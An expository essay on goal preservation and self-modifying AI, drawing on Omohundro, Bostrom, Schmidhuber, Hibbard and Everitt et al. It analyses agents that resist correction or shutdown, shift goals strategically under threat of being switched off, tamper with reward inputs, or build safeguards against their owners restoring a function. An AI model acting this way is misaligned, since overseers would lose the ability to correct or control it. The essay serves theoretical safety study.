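# Whether Rational Goal Change Is Only Goal Preservation by Other Means

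## What does it mean to say that a changed goal still serves the old one?

Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the term "goal preservation" for the tendency of a rational agent to keep its goals. The argument is that an agent considering whether to give up a goal has to judge the proposal by some standard, and the only standard it has at that moment is the goal itself. Most new goals do badly by that standard, but a few do well, because an agent can sometimes get more of what it now wants by ceasing to want it. Writers on the subject usually list such cases as exceptions to goal preservation. But one could also say that they are not exceptions, since the agent gave up its goal in order to serve that goal. Whether this is a real point or only a verbal one depends on what a goal is and what counts as preserving one.

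### Goals as utility functions

The usual way to make "goal" precise is with a utility function, a concept from economics. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent with that function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence. It prefers a world with 200 clips to a world with 100, whatever else the two worlds contain.

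Agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, so they also need a way to compare gambles. For each action, an expected-utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. An action that yields 100 clips with probability 0.5 and otherwise none has an expected utility of 50, so the paperclip maximizer will choose it over a guaranteed 40 clips.

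One argument for treating a rational agent as an expected-utility maximizer is that other agents can waste resources for no gain. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own lights. According to the expected utility theorem, as Omohundro presents it, an agent is safe from such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility. He expects self-improving machines to rid themselves of such faults. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure that the pressure to be coherent is general, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. The expected-utility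 maximizer is therefore best taken as an idealization, useful here because it allows an exact statement of the claim about goal change.

A utility function ranks states of the world, but it is easily mistaken for a score that the agent wants to raise. Omohundro's chess-playing robot shows the difference. Suppose the robot has an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility is the number in the register, it can increase that number directly without playing chess. If its utility is the number of games it actually wins, changing the register doesn't help. Similarly, a machine that maximizes paperclips aims at paperclips, and the "score" is only the theorist's way of describing that aim. The machine therefore has no reason to adopt a different utility function just because it would be easier to satisfy.

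Utility functions represent final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues only as a means. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give an example from chess in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). Capturing the opponent's queen matters because it improves the chance of checkmate. A player who sees a quicker mate and drops the plan to take the queen has changed an instrumental goal and kept the final one. The dispute is about changes to final goals, since nobody disputes that routine instrumental changes like this one are rational.

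Most economic theory, as Miller and colleagues note, takes an agent's utility function as fixed from outside, so economists have had little occasion to ask when an agent should change it. A program that can edit its own code does not fit that assumption. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model such a program by giving every action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. They deliberately overstate the agent's powers by letting it make any such modification at any time. In this model, an agent keeps its goal by selecting the same function again. Keeping a goal is therefore one option among others, and the agent may or may not have a good reason to choose it.

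### Goal-content integrity

Bostrom uses the term goal-content integrity for the reason an agent usually has to keep its final goals. If the agent still has those goals in the future, it is more likely to act then to achieve them, so, he writes, it has "a present instrumental reason to prevent alterations of its final goals". He confines the argument to final goals because an intelligent agent will keep revising its subgoals as it learns.

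The word "instrumental" is important in that statement because Bostrom does not suppose that agents are attached to their goals as people may be attached to their character or habits. The paperclip maximizer values paperclips, and it wants its future self to value them only because that helps to produce them. This reason can cease to apply when circumstances change, much as a reason for carrying an umbrella can. Bostrom accepts this and then describes situations in which an agent may intentionally change its own final goals.

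The best-known illustration is Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of Gandhi and the pill, which appears in *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI and related theory. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he foresees that he would murder people after taking it and he regards that as bad.

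Gandhi refuses the pill because he predicts that he would kill people if he took it. He need not care about his own purity of heart, though the historical Gandhi presumably did. After taking the pill he may well be pleased with his new life and succeed at his new aim, but that gives him no reason to take it, because he does not now want that aim achieved. Goal-content integrity concerns what an agent has reason to attempt, and does not guarantee success. Arbital's entry cautions that an agent can want to keep its preferences but lack the skill to do so. For example, a program that understands its own code poorly might alter its goals by accident while trying to improve something else.

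### The old-goal criterion

Write U1 for the utility function that the agent has when it decides, and U2 for the one that it would have afterwards. The old-goal criterion is the rule that the agent adopts U2 only if

E[U1 | adopt U2] > E[U1 | keep U1]

where E stands for the expected value, given the choice named after the bar. In words: the agent works out what would happen if it had the new goal, works out what would happen if it kept the old one, and compares the two futures by the old one.

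The agent uses U1 to evaluate both sides of the inequality. U2 matters only because adopting it will change what the agent does later and perhaps how others treat the agent. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the example of a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether ecosystem preservation might be a better goal. It has to ask which of the two goals would lead to more paperclips. There is no clear meaning in comparing how well the agent expects to do by U2 after the change with how well it would have done by U1 without it, since the two functions measure different things. The agent also has no reason to care about the result of that comparison.

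Miller and colleagues say that a rational AGI should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current function. Elsewhere in the paper, they call this condition "likely" necessary and sufficient. If the agent expects to do equally well by its current function whether or not it changes, it has no reason to prefer either option.

One example, adapted from the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, shows both the rule and the exception. Programmers have built a paperclip maximizer and discover that it has raised its own intelligence to about the human level. They fear that it will one day turn them into paperclips, and they are thinking of switching it off. The machine considers promising to look after them, but a promise would not bind its future self once the danger had passed, and the programmers would probably realize this. It therefore considers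 actually changing its goal to one that gives half the weight to paperclips and half to the programmers' wishes.

Suppose first that nobody threatens it. With its old goal, it would make 100 clips. With the mixed goal, it would spend part of its effort on its makers and make 50. (The 50 is assumed, since half the weight in a utility function need not mean half the output.) Judged by the old goal, it should not change, because 100 clips are better than 50. This is the normal case, which goal-content integrity describes.

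Under the threat, if the machine keeps its goal, its makers shut it down with probability 0.9 before it has made anything; otherwise, it makes 100 clips. If it adopts the mixed goal, it survives with probability 0.9, in which case it makes 50.

E[U1 | keep U1] = 0.1 × 100 = 10

E[U1 | adopt U2] = 0.9 × 50 = 45

Judged by the old goal, changing is now worth 45 clips and not changing is worth 10. In both versions of the story, the machine has the same values when it decides and decides in the same way. Only the makers' behaviour differs. If the machine would survive with its goal unchanged with probability p, keeping the goal is worth 100p clips, so changing is better only when p is below 0.45. At an even chance of shutdown, keeping the goal is worth 50 clips, so the machine does better not to change.

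Researchers disagree about how often real agents would pass such a threshold. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls the situations in which systems want to change their utility functions rare and artificial, though he grants that the prospect of shutdown could induce a change. His ordinary case is a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Miller and colleagues think that situations favoring a change are very common, and they draw most of their examples from game theory. Both sides accept the criterion but differ about the world the agent is likely to live in, especially about how many other powerful agents it contains and how well they can see the agent's goals.

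### Keeping a goal and serving a goal

Whether the machine in the second version preserved its goal depends on which of two senses of "preserve" we use. An agent can preserve a goal by keeping it, which means that the goal continues to guide its choices. It can also preserve a goal by serving it, which means raising the expected degree to which the goal is achieved, no matter who achieves it or whether the agent still has the goal.

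The change served the machine's old goal, U1, because it raised the expected number of clips from 10 to 45, but the machine no longer has that goal. If it were now offered a plan that would make one extra clip but seriously harm its makers, it would refuse. Before the change it would have accepted, because it gave no weight to its makers' wishes. U2 now guides its choices, and U2 ranks this plan differently from U1.

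The case does not depend on part of the old goal surviving inside the new one, although one could resist it by pointing out that half does. Omohundro describes partial survival when he writes that defeated military systems would rather accept modifications that preserve some of their original goals than be destroyed. Häggström imagines a case in which none of the old goal survives. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems has captured a paperclip maximizer and can read its source code. If the prisoner refuses to adopt ecosystem preservation as its own goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the prisoner agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 clips, the size of a Swedish mountain, while the two of them protect ecosystems elsewhere. The prisoner agrees because this will result in vastly more paperclips than refusing would, and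 from then on it does not care about paperclips at all.

An agent can also keep a goal without serving it well. The machine that refuses to change and is scrapped with its values intact has kept its goal to the end but served it badly. In Gandhi's case, keeping his aversion to murder is also what does the most to prevent murders, so we don't have to decide which of the two he wanted. That may be why the story is so persuasive. Bostrom's formulation does settle the question, because he recommends keeping the goal as a means to serving it. When keeping it no longer helps, his own argument is a reason to give it up.

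Whether a changed goal serves the old one also depends on what the result is compared with. The 45 clips are better than 10, but the machine would have made 100 without the threat. Measured by the old goal, the change limits a loss that the programmers' fear had already caused.

To call every rational change of goal a form of goal preservation is therefore to claim that the change serves the old goal. One open question is whether this old-goal criterion is true of rational agents. It does not hold for every possible design. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the formal version of the argument: that the agent evaluates future scenarios by its current utility function, that it can predict how modifying itself will affect its later behaviour, and that its goal does not itself endorse modification. "Rational" can also mean more than skill in choosing means, which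 is roughly all that Bostrom intends by "intelligence". In his example, somebody who decides to have a child may foresee coming to value the child for its own sake, while placing no particular value on that future child when making the decision. If such a decision can be rational without serving anything the person already wants, the criterion is false of at least some rational agents.

The other question is whether "preservation" is a good name for what the criterion describes, even where the criterion is true. The machine will stop acting like a paperclip maximizer, but someone who hears that it has preserved its goal will expect it to continue.

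## Why would an expected-utility maximizer judge a new goal by its old one?

The threatened machine compared its two futures by counting paperclips, although in one of them it would no longer care about paperclips alone. The reason for doing so lies in the timing of the choice. For an agent that has U1 and is considering U2, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent decides whether to adopt U2 before it has U2.
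2. An expected-utility maximizer ranks its options by the utility function that it has when it decides, which is U1.
3. Therefore, the agent adopts U2 only if it expects more U1-utility from adopting U2 than from keeping U1.
4. After the decision, the agent will act to maximize whichever function it then has.
5. Actions that maximize U1 usually produce more U1-utility than actions that maximize something else.
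6. Therefore, the agent usually keeps U1.

Step 3, the old-goal criterion, allows no exceptions, but step 6, the familiar claim that rational agents keep their goals, allows them because step 5 contains the word "usually". The two conclusions are easy to confuse. An agent that gives up its goal under threat is an exception to step 5, but it is not a counterexample to the criterion.

Omohundro's version of step 5 is that an agent gets the most of what it values by aiming at that rather than at something else. He imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. Unlike most decisions, a change of goal also affects every later decision, so even a subtle change could make the agent behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro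 therefore expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely before editing their own code. He also expects them to write their goals out explicitly, so that later versions will serve the present goals when they edit the code again. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, also concludes that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions, and that a few exceptional ones will want to modify them.

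Step 2 leaves open which utility function the agent should use to score the future. An agent that can modify itself may have different utility functions at different moments. It could score every future moment by the function it has now, or score each one by the function it will have then. This choice is easy to overlook in ordinary prose, but anyone who writes the agent down as a formula has to make it.

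### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

An early formal answer comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, provided that it first proves the rewrite useful. The initial program has one part that deals with the environment, which could be any ordinary learning algorithm, and another part that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function u. Typically, u is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

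u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present program)

It then switches, and the new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Both sides of the inequality use the same u, the function the machine has before the switch. This mechanism implements step 2 of the argument. Schmidhuber lists changing u among the possible self-improvements, provided the new function is provably better according to the old one. A later version, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), similarly lets the machine alter its axioms if the old axioms prove that this is useful.

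This design therefore gives the goal no special protection. The goal is stable because a change to it has to pass the same test as a change to any other part of the program, and most changes of goal would fail. As Schmidhuber points out, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the rewrite takes, whatever the exact utilities are. But whether a new goal would serve u depends on what u is.

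The test also accounts for later changes to the program. If the machine keeps running its present program, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching includes any better rewrite it might find later. A proof that switching is better must account for those possible rewrites and for what the new program will do to itself. A new goal that helped at first but led to a series of harmful changes would fail the test if the harm, measured by the old u, outweighed the early benefit.

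Because the Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes itself, it allows fewer changes than the old-goal criterion does. Any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system contains true statements that it cannot prove, and the machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove, including changes of goal that would serve u. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that replaces ">" with "≥", so that the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that things will not get worse. This version could change its goal for no gain by u's standard, provided it could prove that there would be no loss.

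### Hibbard's proposition

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard took up this question in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) while working on self-delusion, in which an agent manipulates its own observations so that it appears to be succeeding. He proposed to avoid this by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. But an agent that can modify itself might then rewrite its utility function and regain the motive to delude itself, so Hibbard wanted to show that it would not make that change.

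In his model, a policy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns both the agent's next action and the policy that the agent will use from then on. A policy that never modifies the agent simply returns itself every time. The value of a policy is

value now = u(history so far) + γ × (expected value of the next policy after the next action and observation)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later events. The agent picks the combination of action and next policy that has the highest value. The function u remains the same at every step of the calculation, however often the policy changes.

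Hibbard proves by contradiction that this agent's policy always selects itself again (Proposition 4). Suppose that, after some history, switching to a different policy were strictly better than continuing with the present one. Then the different policy would have to do better after at least one possible next observation. But after that observation, the present policy would choose the best available combination of action and successor, as measured by u, so no other policy could do better.

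The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. (Hibbard asks why it should "go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement".) He also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. That last assumption excludes the threatened paperclip maximizer, whose makers decide whether to shut it down based on what they can tell about its goal.

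The same reasoning might seem to prove too much. If an agent judges every new utility function by its present one, it should presumably judge every new belief by its present beliefs, and so never learn anything. Hibbard replies that an agent does not select its predictions by looking forward. It looks back over its history and asks which model of the world best accounts for what it has observed. It can evaluate a change to its utility function only by looking forward, to the effects that the change would have. In his framework, then, past observations can count against a belief but not against a goal. (An agent that treats its observations as evidence about what is valuable would not fit this division so neatly.)

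### Three ways to value the future

Hibbard built his answer to the question about step 2 into his formula, and Everitt and colleagues compare that answer with the alternatives. They argue that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build an agent that values the future in one of two faulty ways. In their model, each action includes selecting the agent's next utility function. To value an action, the agent must therefore settle which utility function it will use to score future events and which policy it expects its future actions to follow.

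A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent scores the whole future by its present utility function, but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself now. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function to score the whole future, but predicts its actions from the policies it will actually have.

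Let h1, h2 and so on stand for the history of outward actions and observations up to each step, leaving out any modifications. Let u1 be the function with which the agent starts, which scores one step at a time (U1 is the discounted total of these scores), and let u2, u3 and so on be the functions that it has later. The three agents then maximize these quantities:

Hedonistic: E[u2(h1) + γ·u3(h2) + γ²·u4(h3) + … | present policy]

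Ignorant: E[u1(h1) + γ·u1(h2) + γ²·u1(h3) + … | present policy]

Realistic: E[u1(h1) + γ·u1(h2) + γ²·u1(h3) + … | later policies]

The condition after the bar specifies the policies that the agent expects to choose its later actions. For a hedonistic agent, the choice of condition does not affect the main result.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility is the reward. The designer expects it to look for good moves, but because of a bug in the interface, submitting a certain command changes the agent's utility function to a constant 1.

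Some invented numbers show how each agent would value this command. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per step while it is trying to win and 0.1 per step once it no longer cares which moves it makes. Suppose also that it makes its usual move in the same step as it submits the command, so its play doesn't get worse until the next step.

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy that predicts later actions | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of setting it to 1 |
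|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have at the time | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command. Theorem 14 generalizes this by showing that any hedonistic agent acts optimally if it sets its utility function to a constant 1. Utility at each step is at most 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ), or 10 in the example. The constant function reaches this maximum however the agent plays, so the agent then has no reason to play well. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues consider, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its high utility, and may be hard to stop. In milder cases, it does not care whether anyone switches it off.

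The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. By Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in the modification they make at some step have the same value for this agent. The outward history is the same under both, and so is the future the agent predicts, because it assumes it will keep following its present policy. It might therefore reprogram itself or damage its own circuits without seeing anything wrong. It correctly scores everything by its present goal, but it leaves out step 4 of the argument, that it will act on whichever utility function it then has. To protect its goal, an agent has to foresee how it would behave with a different one.

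The realistic agent declines, because 1.4 is less than 5. It foresees that it would play badly after the change, and it scores that bad play by its current utility function. However, this function measures the reward the agent receives, which is not quite the same as winning at chess. Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it sends a high reward after every move. The agent would then be changing the input to its utility function, but not the function itself. The designer might end up with equally bad chess from an agent that had kept its goal.

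### What Theorem 16 guarantees

Theorem 16 extends the chess result to realistic agents in general. It assumes that the agent's initial policy is optimal by U1. It also assumes modification-independence, meaning that which utility function or policy the agent has affects its utility and the world's response only through its actions. Everitt and colleagues then prove that, at every later step, the agent's action has as much U1-utility as the action its initial policy would have chosen.

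The proof is by induction. The agent's first action is optimal by U1 because the initial policy is optimal by assumption. Now suppose that the agent's action at some step, which includes selecting the next policy, is also optimal by U1, but that the next policy would respond suboptimally to some observation the agent might make. The agent could have made the same outward move and selected its initial policy instead. Every observation would have been just as likely, since the world does not react to the modification. The initial policy would have done at least as well after every observation, and better after that one. Since the model gives every observation a probability above zero, this alternative would have had a higher expected U1-utility, which contradicts the assumption that the agent's action was optimal. The next policy must therefore act optimally whatever the agent observes, and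 the same reasoning applies to the policy after that.

The theorem does not rule out self-modification. It concerns the value of the agent's actions, and when several options are equally good by U1, the agent may take any of them. It could halve every number in its utility function, because this would not affect its choices. It could also adopt a different goal, provided that pursuing it would always lead the agent to do what the old one required. The theorem guarantees that the agent continues to serve U1, whether or not it keeps U1 as its utility function. Everitt and colleagues are more accurate when they call optimal policies "essentially non-modifying" than when they write, in their conclusions, that the agent "will not self-modify".

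Even so, their result is stronger than Hibbard's. His agent keeps its policy in a tie because he stipulates that it does. As Everitt and colleagues point out, he therefore shows only that some optimal policy never modifies the agent, which is also true of an ignorant agent. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily. For safety, a guarantee about every optimal policy is more useful than proof that a good one exists.

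The guarantee covers every sequence of observations, but only the actions the agent takes. A chess agent might select a later policy that is hopeless in an opening it never plays. This does no harm if the agent never makes a move by mistake, but an agent that sometimes does could find itself in that opening without a sensible reply.

An agent that serves U1 can also act against its designers' wishes. If they specified U1 wrongly and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they built the agent to try unfamiliar actions to learn more about its environment, it may remove that feature, because such exploration typically lowers the utility it expects given its current beliefs. It may disable a procedure for learning better values for a similar reason.

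### How much of this is true by definition?

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its expected U1-utility, given the policies it will actually have. Realistic agents maximize this same quantity, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these agents' good performance is therefore "nearly tautological".

The remark affects how well the theorem supports the argument set out in premises. Everitt and colleagues define the realistic agent as one that judges the future by its present utility function, and they do not derive this from a weaker idea of rationality. The hedonistic agent also maximizes an expected quantity without contradiction. In their conclusions, they accordingly say that goal preservation requires the agent to anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and to "know that it should judge the future by its current utility function".

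Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's original utility function, U1, captures what its designers want, so the designers have a reason to want the agent to judge new goals by U1. The agent's own reason is that its utility function ranks states of the world and is not a score to be raised. A hedonistic agent instead wants to be satisfied, at each moment, by whatever standard it then has. We could also write this desire as a utility function that takes the agent's modifications into account, and by that function, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an excellent choice. Described this way, even the hedonistic agent judges the change by what it wants now.

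Step 3 therefore follows almost directly from the definition of "expected-utility maximizer". This makes it hard to dispute for agents of that kind, but it gives no reason to think that every rational agent is one. The induction goes beyond the definition by showing that every later policy, each selected by the one before, continues to act well as judged by U1. This was not obvious, because the initial policy makes only the first choice. Whether actions aimed at U1 usually serve it best, by contrast, depends on the world the agent is in.

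### Modification-independence

Everitt and colleagues assume modification-independence for both the agent's utility functions and its beliefs about how the world will respond. For utility functions, this rules out keeping an agent's goal fixed by penalizing all self-modification. Such a penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as faster code that leads to the same behaviour. Theorem 16 shows that the penalty is not necessary.

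For beliefs, the assumption is that what the agent observes cannot depend on its modifications, except through what it then does. Everitt and colleagues call this "mainly a technical assumption" and think it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. For an agent whose goals nobody else can see, it may well be. But it also decides the case of the threatened paperclip maximizer. In that story, the machine survived with probability 0.1 if it kept its goal and 0.9 if it changed it, although it had not yet done anything differently. Under modification-independence, the two probabilities have to be the same. Call this common probability p:

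E[U1 | keep U1] = p × 100

E[U1 | adopt U2] = p × 50

Keeping the goal is now better at every value of p above zero. When p is 0.1, keeping it yields an expected 10 clips and changing it yields 5. When p is 0.9, the figures are 90 and 45. The threat of shutdown, however severe, no longer gives the machine a reason to change its goal.

The paper's appendix contains the general version of this point. For every policy that modifies the agent, there is a fixed sequence of responses to the world that produces the same outward actions, and the agent could follow it without modifying itself. If the world reacts only to outward actions and U1 scores only outward histories, the two are worth exactly the same, so a change of goal can at best be harmless. The assumption therefore excludes the cases in which changing goals helps, so Theorem 16 cannot be evidence that such cases are rare.

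Suppose instead that the probability of what happens next may depend on which utility function the agent selects. A realistic agent would still score the future by U1 and predict its own later behaviour correctly. In the original story, it would compare 45 clips with 10 and change its goal. Step 3 of the argument therefore holds without modification-independence. But step 6, that the agent usually keeps U1, now depends on how often the agent's goal affects what happens next, in addition to its actions.

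Omohundro recognizes three kinds of exception to goal preservation, all of which arise because an agent's utility function is a physical thing in the world. An agent's utility function might refer to the function stored inside the agent. The agent might delete parts of the function that it does not expect to need, to save storage space. Or it might add a desire for retribution and reveal this to an opponent as a deterrent. The first case violates the part of modification-independence that concerns utility, and the third violates the part that concerns the world's response, because the opponent reacts to the revealed desire. The second does not arise in the model of Everitt and colleagues, where a utility function takes up no storage space. In all three cases, the agent gains something by altering its utility function that it could not gain by taking the same outward actions with the function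 unaltered.

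## Which changes of goal would the old goal recommend?

Omohundro's three exceptions overlap with four factors that Bostrom lists. The first two exceptions match Bostrom's factors of preferences about one's own goals and of storage costs. The third, deterrence, is an instance of what Bostrom calls social signaling, in which an agent changes its goals because others can perceive them and infer how it will behave. Bostrom also includes social preferences, meaning any wishes other agents have about what goals the agent should have. With suitable numbers, all of these changes satisfy the old-goal criterion, though not all for the same reason.

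### Deleting part of a goal to save its cost

A utility function takes up memory, and consulting it takes computing time. Bostrom writes that if some part of the function uses a lot of either, relative to the chance that this part will ever make a difference, the agent has an instrumental reason to get rid of it.

Suppose a machine's utility function contains a clause about a rare kind of emergency, and that keeping the clause costs the machine 5 units of U1-utility. The emergency has a probability of 0.01. If it happens, a machine with the clause will prevent a loss of 200 units, and a machine without the clause will let the loss occur. Counting only these costs and losses:

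E[U1 | keep the clause] = −5

E[U1 | delete the clause] = 0.01 × (−200) = −2

Judged by the old goal, the machine should delete the clause, which leaves it 3 units better off on average. If the probability of the emergency were above 0.025, the machine would do better to keep the clause.

When the machine decides to change its goal, it still cares about the emergency but considers it too unlikely to justify the resources. After the change, it doesn't care about the emergency at all. In 99 cases out of 100, nobody could tell from its behaviour that anything had changed. But if the emergency did occur, the machine would not take even an easy precaution against it. Saying that the machine had preserved its goal would badly mislead anyone who relied on it for protection in emergencies.

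An agent can harmlessly delete a clause of its goal that can no longer apply. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the AGI has settled the conjecture, half of its utility function is irrelevant. It has no need to change the function, except perhaps to save memory. If it deletes the irrelevant half, the old and new functions still assign the same utility to every outcome the AGI considers possible, so this is hardly a change of goal.

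Omohundro thinks the storage case is probably not very likely. That is plausible for a machine that counts paperclips, because its utility function is short. A function that covered everything people care about might be long enough for the saved storage to matter.

### Wanting to have a different goal

Some agents want to change their own values. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by certain values, such as compassion. Let U1 be the number of clips plus 30 units if the agent is compassionate. The agent makes 100 clips without compassion but only 80 with it, because it then spends some of its time helping others. Becoming compassionate therefore raises U1 from 100 to 110.

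E[U1 | keep U1] = 100

E[U1 | become compassionate] = 80 + 30 = 110

The old goal recommends the change, and would do so as long as compassion cost the agent fewer than 30 clips.

It would be wrong to call this goal preservation by other means, because the agent achieves part of its goal by becoming compassionate. The threatened paperclip maximizer changed its goal to stay in operation, and it would rather have stayed in operation unchanged. The agent in this example wants compassion itself. If someone offered to provide the 80 clips and all the help that its compassion would give others, but to leave it as indifferent to other people as before, it would refuse, because it would lose the 30 units. When a paperclip maximizer makes a paperclip, we say it is achieving its goal, and we don't look for a further goal that the paperclip preserves. The same applies to this agent when it becomes compassionate.

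Omohundro gives a stranger example, an agent whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function equals zero. As long as it stores its present function, U1, it accumulates no utility. To achieve anything by U1, it must replace that function with one that assigns zero to every outcome. After that it will not care about anything, including whether the new function stays in place, so it has to protect the change beforehand. Suppose its owners would notice the fault and restore a working function after 10 years, but a year spent building safeguards would delay them for 50. By U1, the agent should build the safeguards and then make the change.

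Omohundro calls this a very obscure utility function and doubts that anyone would want to build a system with it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives a reason to take the wider category seriously. It warns that the formal argument assumes a goal does not endorse its own modification, and that this assumption may fail, especially when a machine has learned its reward or utility function. A machine that learned its values from people might, for example, pick up some of their wishes about what kind of person to be. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examines self-referential contradictions as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory. He finds the criticisms far from conclusive but thinks the theory needs more rigorous foundations.

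Human cases are harder to classify. Bostrom offers two explanations of why someone might choose to have a child while expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. The parent may place a final value on becoming someone who cares about another person in this way. If so, the change is part of what the parent already wants, as compassion was for the agent above. Or the parent may want certain experiences and a certain place in society that may be impossible without the change. Such a parent accepts the new goal to get these other things, and might have been content to have them without it. An observer could not easily tell which motive a parent has, and the parent might not know either.

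### Goals that other agents can see

Strategic goal change means adopting a new goal because other agents will respond better to an agent that has it. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they think account for most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

1. Judged by its old utility function, the AGI expects the change to leave it better off.
2. It matters to the AGI how others treat it.
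3. Others can see, at least in part, what its utility function is.

Condition 1 is the old-goal criterion. The other two describe the circumstances in which an AGI is likely to meet it. If an AGI rapidly became the most powerful being in the universe, it would probably keep its goal, because it would have little to gain from better treatment by others. Miller and colleagues call observability a necessary condition. Observability is necessary for changes meant to influence other agents, but an agent can save memory or become compassionate without anyone watching. They do allow for an agent that gets utility directly from changing its utility function, and they mention memory use in passing.

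Omohundro credits the example of deterrence to Carl Shulman. Suppose an agent that values only clips has 100 of them, and a rival is considering an attack that would destroy 60. The agent would lose another 20 clips by retaliating and would recover none, so it would not retaliate. The rival knows this and attacks. Now suppose that if the agent visibly acquires a desire for revenge, the probability of an attack falls to 0.1.

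E[U1 | keep U1] = 100 − 60 = 40

E[U1 | add a desire for revenge] = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (40 − 20) = 92

The old goal recommends this change as long as the probability of an attack afterwards is below 0.75. But if the rival never learns of the new desire, it attacks as before. The agent then gives up clips to take revenge and ends up with 20, so by the old goal's standard a hidden desire for revenge is worse than no desire for revenge.

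The rival must also believe what it is shown. Miller and colleagues quote Omohundro's remark that this requirement "introduces additional complexities", and suggest that an AGI could show others its code or rewrite it to make its goals easier to read. A group of AGIs that did not want to expose all their code could let a program read it and report only their utility functions. An agent's behaviour also reveals its goals, because it can disguise them only by sometimes acting against its interests. An AGI that expects to meet its equals might consider what its treatment of life on Earth would signal to them.

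Other agents may also offer a system something in return for changing its goals. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept money to promote a marketer's products, and that a criminal system might agree to adopt law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. If a chess robot could afford electricity for only 10 games, but could play 60 if it came to value a sponsor's sales, the change would serve its old goal. Bostrom's category of social preferences covers such cases, and he points out that an agent might also change its goals to frustrate what others want.

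Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller and colleagues accept a weak version, on which every such combination is possible in some environment, but reject a strong version, on which every combination is possible in every environment. They argue that when an AGI is among other powerful agents, a more intelligent one will understand game theory better and will see different changes to its goals as worth making, so its goals will depend on its intelligence. They remark that such cases could also count as counterexamples to goal integrity, though these cases are not counterexamples to the old-goal criterion.

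### Two firms that stop maximizing profit

Economists worked out an exact model of strategic goal change in the 1980s, although they described it as a way of paying managers. John Vickers published an early version in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, then studied owners who want profit and set the incentives for the managers running their firms. Rewarding a manager strictly for profit is not always the best way for an owner to get it.

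Take two firms that sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision, and the price falls as total output rises. Let the price minus the cost of making a unit be 90 minus total output. If the firms produce q1 and q2 units, the first firm's profit is

(90 − q1 − q2) × q1

For any given q2, the first firm's profit is highest when q1 = (90 − q2)/2. The same rule applies to the second firm with q1 and q2 exchanged. If both firms maximize profit, both rules hold only when each firm produces 30 units. The margin on each unit is then 90 − 60 = 30, so each firm earns 900.

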